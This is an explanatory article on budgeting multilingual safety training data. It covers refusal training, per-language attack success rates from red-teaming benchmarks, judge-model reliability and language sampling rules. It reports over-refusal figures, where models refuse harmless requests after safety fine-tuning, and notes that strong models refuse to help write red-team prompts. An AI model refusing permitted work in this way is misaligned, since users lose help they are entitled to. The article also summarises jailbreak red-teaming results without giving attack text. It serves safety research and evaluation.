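# Budgeting a multilingual safety data mixture across high- and low-resource languages

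## What a multilingual safety data mixture contains

Developers want large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. They train this behaviour with *safety data*, which are pairs of a harmful or sensitive request and the response the developers want. Good examples are scarce, so a developer has a limited number, the *safety budget*, to divide among the languages that users write in. The *mixture* is the resulting share of each language and each kind of example.

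The division matters because refusals that a model learns in English do not reliably carry over to other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested the open model Olmo 3.1 32B on 200 harmful requests in English and in translations covering 59 other languages. The model gave harmful answers to none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. The problem tends to be worst in *low-resource* languages such as Yoruba or Hausa, which have little digital text and annotated data for training. *High-resource* languages such as English, Mandarin and Spanish have plenty of both.

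Developers therefore have to decide which languages get safety data. Some pick a few "anchor" languages and hope that the effect spreads to others. Developers also have to decide how much each language gets, which can range from a share proportional to its available data to an equal share for every language. The examples can cover just the harms that people recognise almost everywhere, or also those that only someone with local knowledge would spot. The mixture also needs enough harmless requests that the model doesn't start refusing those too, and developers have to decide how many to include.

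### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model simply continues whatever text it gets. Neuwinger and colleagues ran several base models on a multilingual set of *red-teaming* prompts, which people write to make a model misbehave. The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is better. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.8%, while the instruction-tuned version, which Meta offers for chat, scored 0.8%.

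The two stages are less separate than those numbers suggest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the model report from the Swiss team that builds the open Apertus models, describes mixing a small share of instruction-formatted text into the last phase of pretraining. The 8B base model scored 0.4% on the same red-teaming set. When the team repeated the instruction-formatted text five times, scores on other benchmarks rose but safety got worse, which the team attributed to overfitting to the small refusal subsets.

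Most refusal behaviour, though, comes from two later steps. One is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on requests $x$ paired with good responses $y_+$. Training raises the probability of each good response by minimising the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_+|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_+|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The loss is 4.6 for a response with probability 0.01 and 0.7 for one with probability 0.5. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal, and the model learns to refuse in much the same way as it learns any other response.

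*Preference training* adds a bad response $y_-$ to each example and teaches the model to favour one over the other. The most common method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, an early study of multilingual safety mixtures, write its loss as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

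Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before this step. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy, with a larger $\beta$ allowing less drift. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

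In a safety pair, the preferred response is a refusal if the request is harmful. If the request is harmless, the preferred response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is *over-refusal*, the main side effect of safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over languages, SFT cut ASR from 15.9% to 1.7% but raised over-refusal from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then reduced over-refusal to 5.3%, with ASR at 2.0%. In Olmo 3 7B, over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after SFT and fell only to 19.8% after DPO.

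### Three kinds of example

The data behind those runs give a good picture of a whole mixture, because Neuwinger and colleagues list every component with both its number of rows and its weight in training. Added up into three groups, the SFT data look like this:

| Kind of example | Response the model learns | Rows | Share of rows | Share of training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 207,792 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
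| Benign look-alikes | Helpful answer | 201,024 | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| General instructions | Ordinary answer | 1,851,189 | 81.9% | 73.5% |

The harmful requests include plain ones, translated ones, ones that mention local names and institutions, and ones wrapped in a "jailbreak", which is text meant to keep the model from refusing.

Benign look-alikes share their wording with harmful requests but ask for something innocent, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Neuwinger and colleagues make them from templates. A language model replaces the phrases that make a request harmful with typed slots, such as one for an illicit substance, which can then be filled with dangerous or safe things to produce matching harmful and harmless requests. The team also needed about 25,000 short harmless requests of the "Write..." or "Explain..." type. Without them, nearly all the short task requests in the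 safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could learn that short requests are dangerous.

General instructions, which are unrelated to safety, keep the model useful. When the same team fine-tuned the first Apertus 8B base model on the safety data alone, the model scored 46.8% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 67.8% when the general data was included. Its ASR was almost the same (3.0% against 3.3%).

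Each kind of example in a multilingual mixture can have its own distribution of languages. Aakanksha and colleagues used six languages, and their main mixture had 5,457 safety examples among 35,457, or about 15%. For the general part, they translated 10,000 English examples into the target languages, so that the mixture included ordinary questions in languages such as Hindi as well as harmful ones. To bound the results, they also trained on mixtures with no safety data and with only safety data. They considered the 15% mixture closest to how developers train real products.

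### What to count

Translating one harmful English request into 40 languages adds 40 examples to the training file, but they all express the same idea, so the size of a budget is hard to state.

A safety collection can have many examples but few original prompts behind them. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 red-teaming prompts, around 900 per language. Neuwinger and colleagues took 2,500 English prompts from an existing collection and automatically expanded them into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, roughly 720 for each original, or *seed prompt*. The automatic collection has about 240 times as many examples as the handwritten one, but only a third as many seeds if each handwritten prompt counts as one. The prompts expanded from a single seed do vary somewhat, since the pipeline put over 2.8 million distinct entities into the harmful slots,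 but the situations they describe still come from 2,500 English texts.

The advice about adding a language can reverse depending on whether the budget is counted in seeds or training examples. If seeds are scarce and translation is nearly free, a forty-first language takes nothing away from the other forty. If the number of training examples is fixed, every new language shrinks the shares of the others. Experiments often change the shares and the total together. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the balanced run uses 2,889 samples in each of 12 languages, 34,668 in total, while the English-only run uses only the 2,889 English samples. Few studies change the shares while holding the total fixed, so it is hard to tell whether a given improvement came from the shares or the total.

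The mixture also looks different when measured in money or annotator hours. Machine translation is cheap, hiring native speakers to write new harmful prompts is expensive, and other options fall in between. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), the makers of the XSafety dataset started with 2,800 queries, machine-translated them, and had professionals proofread the translations twice. The result counts as 28,000 examples in ten languages. Equal hours per language would probably not produce equal numbers of examples, since qualified writers are harder to find in some languages than in others.

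Example quality also matters, so a raw count seems to be a poor measure of the training a language has received. The systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 translated training samples, filtered for quality, matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. That experiment concerned alignment training in general, so it doesn't show how many unfiltered refusal examples a filtered one can replace.

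Token counts matter because they drive how much compute training uses, but they aren't proportional to example counts. In the fine-tuning run for Apertus 1.5 8B, which also included images and audio, text made up 13.6% of the sequences but 7.8% of the tokens. A similar gap can occur between languages because tokenizers often break words in under-represented scripts into many small fragments, so a fixed number of tokens covers fewer sentences in those languages.

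Finally, developers can give some examples more weight in training. In the SFT data of Neuwinger and colleagues, plain harmful requests make up 0.9% of the rows and 2.5% of the weight, while jailbreak-wrapped ones make up 2.5% of the rows and 2.0% of the weight. Per row, a plain harmful request counts about 3.4 times as much as a wrapped one. Weighting would also work for languages. A developer with only a few hundred Zulu examples could raise their weight instead of commissioning more, at the risk of the overfitting that the Apertus team ran into.

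### Why English is the default

English can end up with most of the budget without anyone deciding to favour it. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for language technology. They excluded the 28% unrelated to safety and found that English-only work dominated every topic. Its lead over all other work grew from 5 publications in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the English-only publications did not name English as the language studied.

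The survey covers a single family of venues and includes only papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety", so it could miss work on, say, hate speech in Bulgarian. A tenfold gap is large enough that such omissions probably don't change the conclusion much.

Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records, trace the imbalance to pretraining. Models get far less pretraining text in low-resource languages and so represent them poorly, which limits what any later safety data can achieve. Native-language preference data are scarce. Most benchmarks are translated from English and miss local harms, so developers have weak evidence of where models fail and little reason to collect the missing data. They call this a reinforcing cycle. They also found that African languages are less well served by benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

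Neuwinger and colleagues point out that recruiting native speakers to write disturbing prompts is slow and expensive, and that machine translation doesn't supply local context. A strong language model could write or translate the prompts, but such models often refuse because the material is harmful by design. The team uses templates with the dangerous phrases removed, partly so that the model has nothing to refuse. English doesn't need this workaround because collections of harmful English prompts already exist, including the two that this team built on.

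### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial developer divided its safety data among languages. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking chat models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. That count dates from May 2025. Describing such training also requires much less disclosure than publishing each language's share of the data.

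Even the unusually detailed *Apertus 1.5* report doesn't break down its safety data by language. Its table of fine-tuning text lists 3,707,851 samples by source, about 26% of which are multilingual chat. The only source with safety in its name contributes 13,765 samples, or 0.4%, compared with 15% in the mixture of Aakanksha and colleagues. The last training stage of the 8B model, which aligns it with a charter of values, uses 8,354 prompts from an English safety dataset.

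Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, points to a related gap in testing. Before release, the Apertus team evaluated safety by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, but not in Romansh or Swiss German. The fine-tuning data include 46,078 samples in varieties of Romansh and 2,674 in Swiss German, so the developers clearly wanted the model to work in both. The published counts don't show how many of the 13,765 safety samples, if any, are in either language.

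## Measuring failure rates language by language

To put safety data where the model fails most, a developer needs to red-team the model in each language and measure its attack success rate (ASR).

Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming collection, and turned each into three templates (a translation and two paraphrases) in each of 60 languages. A language model filled the slots in each template in up to five ways, giving up to 15 prompts per request and language. The full set has 173,743 prompts, or about 2,900 per language. The model under test answers each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token to avoid randomness. Another language model, the *judge*, then reads the prompt and answer and decides whether the answer is harmful.

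The resulting ASR is calculated per prompt rather than per request. The open model Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated prompts. But each request had around 870 variants across the languages, and for 42.5% of the requests, at least one variant got a harmful answer. The per-prompt rate is more relevant to a developer worried about a single careless question, and the per-request rate to one worried about a patient attacker.

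### Translated or native prompts

Testers can translate one set of prompts into every language or pay native speakers to write new ones. Translation keeps the content the same, which matters because models fail at very different rates on different harms. In the HarmBench test, Apertus 8B failed on 25.1% of misinformation prompts and 3.8% of harassment and bullying prompts. If the Serbian writers wrote mostly misinformation prompts and the Hindi writers wrote mostly harassment prompts, Serbian would look less safe than Hindi even if the model were equally safe in both.

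Aakanksha and colleagues had this problem with their handwritten prompts, because some native speakers wrote about more severe harms than others. They therefore built a second test set by translating the English prompts into their other languages, and used it when they wanted to test every language on the same questions. A translated test misses most local harms, and it can measure the wrong thing if the translation is bad.

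Few people have checked the translations for most languages. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to rate the naturalness of prompts in 11 languages, and the average rating was 4.43 out of 5. English scored 4.99, French 3.64 and Greek 3.38, though French and Greek had only one rater each. Ten of the languages are European and the other is Chinese, so no human rater looked at the prompts in Yoruba, Hausa or Bengali, which have some of the highest failure rates.

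### Which languages fail, and for which model

The table gives ASR only for the eight open models in the evaluation, so it omits the strongest commercial ones. The "English variants" went through the same templates and slot-filling as the translations, so they make a fairer comparison than the original requests.

| Model | Original English requests | English variants | Translated variants | Among its worst languages |
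|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | Albanian 25.8%, Bengali 25.1% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | Hungarian 24.0%, Croatian 21.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | Swahili 17.8%, Armenian 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | Yoruba 16.0%, Nepali 15.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | Basque 10.3%, Estonian 7.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | Yoruba 15.5%, Hausa 11.1% |
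| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | Zulu 3.1%, Basque 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | Zulu 1.2%, Hausa 0.8% |

Olmo has the widest gap between English and other languages, Qwen is safe nearly everywhere, and Llama does worse in English than in the average translated language. Comparing Llama's 13.0% on the original requests with its 5.3% on translations exaggerates this difference, because Llama fails on only 8.0% of the English variants. Despite the lower average, Llama's ASR was above 8.0% in 15 of the 59 other languages, including Japanese (14.5%) and Korean (11.0%), which have plenty of digital text.

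The language that most needs safety data depends on the model. Japanese was one of Gemma's best languages, with a failure rate of 1.9%, but one of Llama's worst. Low-resource languages don't always need the most data either. Apertus 70B failed on 7.1% of prompts in Zulu and 10.9% in Yoruba, but 19.5% in Polish and 24.0% in Hungarian.

The lower figures for Zulu and Yoruba may partly reflect the model's weak skills in those languages. A model that misunderstands a request, or can't write a coherent reply, will rarely give harmful help. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus 70B got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic prompts in another set. They excluded those answers, so the Amharic ASR of 9.0% on that set covers only the usable minority. A better model might answer more of those requests and have a higher ASR in Amharic.

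The ranking also changes with the prompts. The adversarial set comes from 500 requests, nearly all in adversarial wording, in 44 languages. Yoruba was Llama's worst language on HarmBench, with an ASR of 16.0%, but its ASR was 9.9% on the adversarial set, where seven languages did worse. Llama's ASR was higher on the adversarial set in Arabic (10.9%, up from 3.4%) and Chinese (12.2%, up from 5.0%). A developer who tested only direct requests would have given Arabic and Chinese middling priority, although both were among Llama's four worst languages on the adversarial set.

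### How much is sampling error

Some differences between languages come from the luck of which prompts the testers picked. If a model has a true failure rate of $p$ and the testers use $n$ independent prompts, the measured rate will fall within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one about 95% of the time. At a failure rate of 10%, 200 prompts give a margin of about 4 points, and 50 prompts give about 8. A language that scores 10% on 50 prompts could easily have a true rate of 4% or 18%.

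Small tests are nearly useless for ranking languages by failure rate. Suppose a model fails exactly 10% of the time in each of 60 languages, and testers use 50 prompts per language. By chance alone, the worst language would typically show a failure rate of around 20% and the best around 2%. A developer who divided the budget in proportion to these results would give one language ten times as much as another, even though their true failure rates are the same. Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 independent prompts per language, at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

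Olmo gave no harmful answers to the 200 original English requests, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails 1.5% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

A large number of prompts doesn't guarantee a precise failure rate, because translations and paraphrases of the same request are not independent. A model that has learned to refuse a question about a particular poison in French will probably also refuse it in Danish and in all its paraphrases. To allow for this, Neuwinger and colleagues drew 200 requests at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, kept all the variants of each drawn request together, and recalculated the attack success rate. They did this 2,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

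Olmo's 13.7% on translated prompts has a range of 12.2% to 15.2%, or about ±1.5 points. That is about as precise as a test with 2,000 independent prompts, whereas some 170,000 independent prompts would have given ±0.16 points. The same thing happens within a single language. In English, the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.9%, with a range of 7.3% to 12.7%, which is about as precise as a test with 470 independent prompts rather than 2,900.

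Adding paraphrases or languages to the same 200 requests therefore improves precision only a little, while writing new requests improves it much more. Shared requests do help with comparisons. If French and Danish are tested on the same requests, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, and some of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other.

Several gaps in the table are too small to trust. Gemma's range is 3.5% to 10.0% on the original English requests and 3.3% to 5.2% on translations, so it is unclear whether Gemma is less safe in English. The ranges for Apertus 8B also overlap (5.0% to 12.5% and 8.4% to 11.9%). The ranges for Olmo are far apart, as are those for Llama on the original requests.

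### How far to trust the judge

These figures depend on the judge labeling answers correctly in all 60 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model from OpenAI for classifying unsafe content. To check its labels, they had two other models label a sample of the same answers: Llama 3.3 70B, this time as a judge, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier.

The sample included 2,496 answers to harmful prompts. Safeguard labeled 1,134 of them harmful, and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same label to only 523 of those. Of the 1,362 answers that Safeguard labeled safe, Llama 3.3 70B labeled only 29 harmful. The team attributes the difference to Safeguard being stricter, since it also counts partly compliant answers and information with both harmful and legitimate uses as harmful.

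The two judges gave the same label to 74% of the answers, but they would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge says "harmful". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With $p_o = 0.74$ and $p_e = 0.53$, kappa comes to 0.46, which is moderate. It varies with the language:

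| Judge compared with Safeguard | English | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, most of the drop in agreement comes between English and the other high-resource languages, while for Llama Guard 4 agreement keeps falling as resources shrink. Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are, so differences in the answers could explain part of the pattern. Still, the judges seem to agree least in the languages where developers have the least other evidence.

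The choice of judge can change the conclusion. Apertus 8B's HarmBench ASR was 4.1 points higher on translated prompts than on English ones with Safeguard as the judge, and 3.5 points higher with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama Guard 4 it was 1.6 points lower, which made the model look less safe in English, but the team considers that estimate too noisy to be conclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, ASR was higher on translated prompts with all three judges, but the gap was 5.7 points with Safeguard and 10.5 with Llama 3.3 70B.

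The experts in that study rated only the prompts and no human labelled these answers, so it's unclear which judge is most accurate. Aakanksha and colleagues did pay native speakers of six languages to label answers to a sample of held-out prompts. GPT-4, their usual judge, rated 30.8% of the base model's answers harmful, while the humans rated 56.7% harmful. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 66.8% of answers.

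Those three numbers imply that GPT-4 caught about 48% of the answers that people found harmful. After supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4 rated 11.2% of answers harmful and people rated 25.6% harmful, with 81.8% agreement, which implies that GPT-4 caught only about 36%. These estimates are rough because GPT-4's figures are averages over ten random samples. They suggest that a developer can't measure a judge's error once and apply the same correction to every later model. GPT-4 was more reliable for comparing models, since it ranked the base model and its three trained versions in the same order as people did.

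A judge that misses the same share of harmful answers everywhere would distort every ASR alike and leave the ranking of languages intact. Trouble starts when it misses more in some languages. If $s$ is the share of harmful answers that it catches and $c$ the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes, the measured rate is

$$r = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in both English and Yoruba, and a judge raises no false alarms but catches 80% of the harmful English answers and 50% of the harmful Yoruba ones. The measured failure rates would be 8% in English and 5% in Yoruba. A developer allocating data by these rates would give Yoruba less than English because the judge misses more harmful answers in Yoruba.

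Such differences are plausible. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia. Average agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two raters), was 0.49 when the judge picked the better of two answers and 0.31 when it scored a single answer. Labelling an answer harmful or harmless is much closer to the second task. The remedy is to have native speakers label a few hundred answers per language, estimate $s$ and $c$ from those labels, and solve the equation for $p$. The developer has to pay for this labelling in each language, and probably again for each major version of the model.

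### What governments have tested

Governments have begun to run their own multilingual tests, with more human labour and fewer prompts. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge with partner institutes in nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person and 308 people online.

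They looked for cultural bias, such as stereotypes about a region or an ethnic group, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users would. The in-person event used English, Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, and the online one added Tamil. The four models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's participants tested three of the models without knowing which was which.

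Participants flagged answers they thought were biased, and trained annotators reviewed the flags. In the in-person event, the annotators accepted 408 of 829 flagged English answers as biased (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67.2%). IMDA concluded that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well outside English, with Mandarin and Hindi as exceptions.

These percentages divide accepted answers by flagged ones, whereas an ASR divides harmful answers by all prompts. A participant who flags only blatant cases will have a high acceptance rate even if the model rarely fails. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for its language, so part of the 18-point gap may come from stricter or more knowledgeable scoring. IMDA warns that participants' language skills affected the result and calls the findings indicative. They are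 better evidence of what kinds of bias the training examples should cover than of how many examples each language needs.

The 2026 edition shifted its focus to leaks of private data from AI applications and had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* quotes IMDA officials as saying that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

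*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in ten languages by government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore ran all the tests, and both a judge model and human annotators labelled the answers, partly to find out whether the model could replace the annotators. The participants recommend testing any judge with different models, and with instructions in different wordings and languages, before relying on it.

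They took some of that advice in a follow-up on AI agents, which use software tools as well as answer questions. For *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they translated English test sets on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. They also translated the judge's instructions into each task's language to see whether the judge's reasoning changed. This time they used two judge models, and human annotators checked the labels.

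## Proportional, uniform and temperature sampling

The most common rules for dividing a training budget among languages are based only on how many examples each language already has. They don't use failure rates, which show where a model needs safety data. These rules come from machine translation and pretraining, where English can have tens of thousands of times as much text as the smallest language.

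### One formula for the whole family

Suppose a developer has $n_l$ examples in each language $l$ and a budget that limits training to a fixed number of them. The simplest method, *proportional sampling*, is to pool all the examples and draw at random, so that each language's share of the budget equals its share of the pool. If there are 80 times as many English examples as Swahili ones, English gets 80 times as much of the budget.

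The developer can narrow that gap by raising each stock to a power between 0 and 1, then dividing by the total so that the shares add up to 1:

$$p_l = \frac{n_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of language $l$ and τ is the *sampling temperature*, which is unrelated to the temperature used when generating text. Dividing one language's share by another's cancels the sum:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \left(\frac{n_i}{n_j}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

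At τ = 1 the shares have the same ratio as the stocks, so sampling is proportional. At τ = 2 a ratio of 80 shrinks to its square root, about 8.9, and at τ = 5 it shrinks to about 2.4. As τ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the ratio approaches 1, whatever the stocks. In the limit every language gets the same share, which is *uniform sampling*.

Some papers write the exponent as α = 1/τ, so a high α means nearly proportional sampling. This is why odd-looking values of τ such as 1.43 and 3.33 appear in the literature: they correspond to α = 0.7 and α = 0.3. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier multilingual models. Two used τ = 1.43, one used 2 and two used 3.33. Some researchers still choose values close to proportional sampling. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) used τ = 1.21 for models covering 11 Southeast Asian languages.

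### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A developer has 100,000 safety examples, mostly in English, and a budget of 10,000.

| Rule | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Passes over the Swahili stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 80,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | |
| Proportional (τ = 1) | 8,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 100 | 0.1 |
| τ = 2 | 5,655 | 2,449 | 1,264 | 632 | 0.6 |
| τ = 5 | 3,730 | 2,669 | 2,049 | 1,553 | 1.6 |
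| Uniform | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| UniMax, one pass at most | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Moving from proportional sampling to τ = 2 gives Swahili six times as many examples and takes 29% of the examples from English. Up to about τ = 2.8, the extra Swahili examples are all new to the model. Beyond that, the developer runs out of Swahili examples and can fill the quota only by repeating them.

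The formula doesn't account for the budget, so a τ that is harmless in one training run can cause repetition in another. With a budget of 100,000, τ = 2 would require 6,322 Swahili examples, or more than six passes over the available data, while leaving about 23,000 English examples unused.

### Capping the number of passes

Chung and colleagues, at Google Research, designed *UniMax* to share a budget as equally as possible without repeating any language too often. The developer caps the number of passes over each language's data and sorts the languages from least data to most. Starting with the smallest, the developer divides the remaining budget by the number of languages left. The language gets that share, or the most its cap allows if that is less. The developer subtracts this amount from the budget and moves on to the next language.

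In the example, an equal share for Swahili would be 2,500, but it has only 1,000 examples, so a cap of one pass limits it to 1,000. The remaining 9,000 give 3,000 to each of the other three languages, and even Hindi has enough examples for that. A cap of two passes would give Swahili 2,000 and the others about 2,667 each. A cap of 2.5 or more gives the same result as uniform sampling.

UniMax cuts English's share more than τ = 5 does, because it ignores differences in size among languages that have enough data. It was meant for web text, where those differences are extreme. In mC4, a large multilingual collection of web pages, English has about 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba. Chung and colleagues calculated that using τ = 3.33 with a training budget of a trillion tokens, as popular models had done, would repeat the data for the smallest languages more than 100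 times.

### What repetition does to a model

A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it. Its predictions keep improving on that text but get worse on new text in the same language, which is called *overfitting*. Chung and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained three sizes at τ = 3.33 and tracked the loss on held-out Yoruba. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed a little, and the largest showed clear overfitting. With longer training, even the smallest began to overfit after around 300,000 steps.

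A model can overfit low-resource languages before it has finished learning high-resource ones, so a developer can't simply stop training early. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic overfitted the low-resource languages before it converged on English, which had 16,745 times as much text as Gaelic.

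A cap had a weaker effect on task performance. On a question-answering test written by native speakers, Chung and colleagues measured 81.2 for proportional sampling, 82.8 for τ = 3.33 and 83.1 for UniMax. In a shorter run, caps of one, five and ten passes scored 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. They ran both comparisons on the smallest of the three model sizes, where overfitting was weakest, so the results may understate the benefit of a cap in larger models. But Choi and colleagues tried UniMax on their five languages and found it no better than τ = 3.33.

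### Which languages gain and which lose

A higher τ usually helps languages with little data and hurts those with a lot. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained a model to translate from English into several languages and scored it by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising τ from 1 to 5 improved Hausa from 41.9 to 46.3 and Kazakh from 22.4 to 26.8, while Spanish fell from 38.9 to 36.9. Uyghur, which had the least data, also fell, from 10.8 to 9.4. Kazakh had only slightly more data than Uyghur (83,000 sentence pairs against 76,000), so the amount of data doesn't explain why Kazakh improved and Uyghur got worse.

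*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), the report on a small model with a special focus on Russian, gives a more recent comparison. The team trained models on nearly 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia with four sampling rules and measured *perplexity* on each language. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

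| Rule | English | Russian | German | Arabic | Bulgarian | Smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.37 | 5.68 | 7.77 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| τ = 1.43 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 7.82 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| τ = 3.33 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 8.34 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, six passes at most | 8.68 | 6.14 | 8.72 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

Mild temperature sampling (τ = 1.43) raised English perplexity by about 1% and lowered the smallest language's by 8%. At τ = 3.33, English perplexity rose by 14% and the smallest language's fell by 17%. UniMax hurt the large languages most and barely helped any language. The team kept proportional sampling because English and Russian mattered most to them. A developer who cared equally about all the languages could reasonably choose τ = 1.43 from the same results.

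Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, fixed English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and varied only how the other 60 billion were divided. With 25 other languages, the model averaged 50.1% on English benchmarks when those languages were sampled in their natural proportions and 43.2% when they were sampled at τ = 3.3. With 400 other languages, the scores were 49.6% and 42.1%.

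The amount of English was the same in all these runs, so the other languages must have caused the difference. Foroutan and colleagues think English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get less data at a high τ. They also blame noisy text in the smallest languages, which a high τ samples more often. This explanation is incomplete, because with 25 languages the loss on held-out English text was almost identical under the two rules (2.678 and 2.675), even though the benchmark scores were seven points apart.

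The same researchers also separated the effect of a language's share of the mixture from the effect of its token count. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the English part, the loss in other languages stayed stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they held the non-English part at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, the other languages were largely unaffected even with English at 60%. So the harm to other languages came mostly from losing tokens rather than from having a smaller share. Adding English safety examples without removing Hindi ones may therefore do Hindi little harm, though no one has shown this for refusals.

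### Changing the shares during training

Instead of choosing one τ, a developer can change the shares partway through. The studies disagree about which way to change them.

Choi and colleagues trained on English alone, reset the optimiser and the learning rate, then trained on all five languages at τ = 3.33. This gave better results in Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili than using τ = 3.33 throughout. The small languages benefited from what the model had already learned in English, and they appeared only in the second phase, which was short enough to limit overfitting. The second phase had to include English as well. In a translation experiment, training only on the small language pair in that phase made the model forget the large pair and overfit the small one. Starting with one language gave no benefit when both languages had plenty of data.

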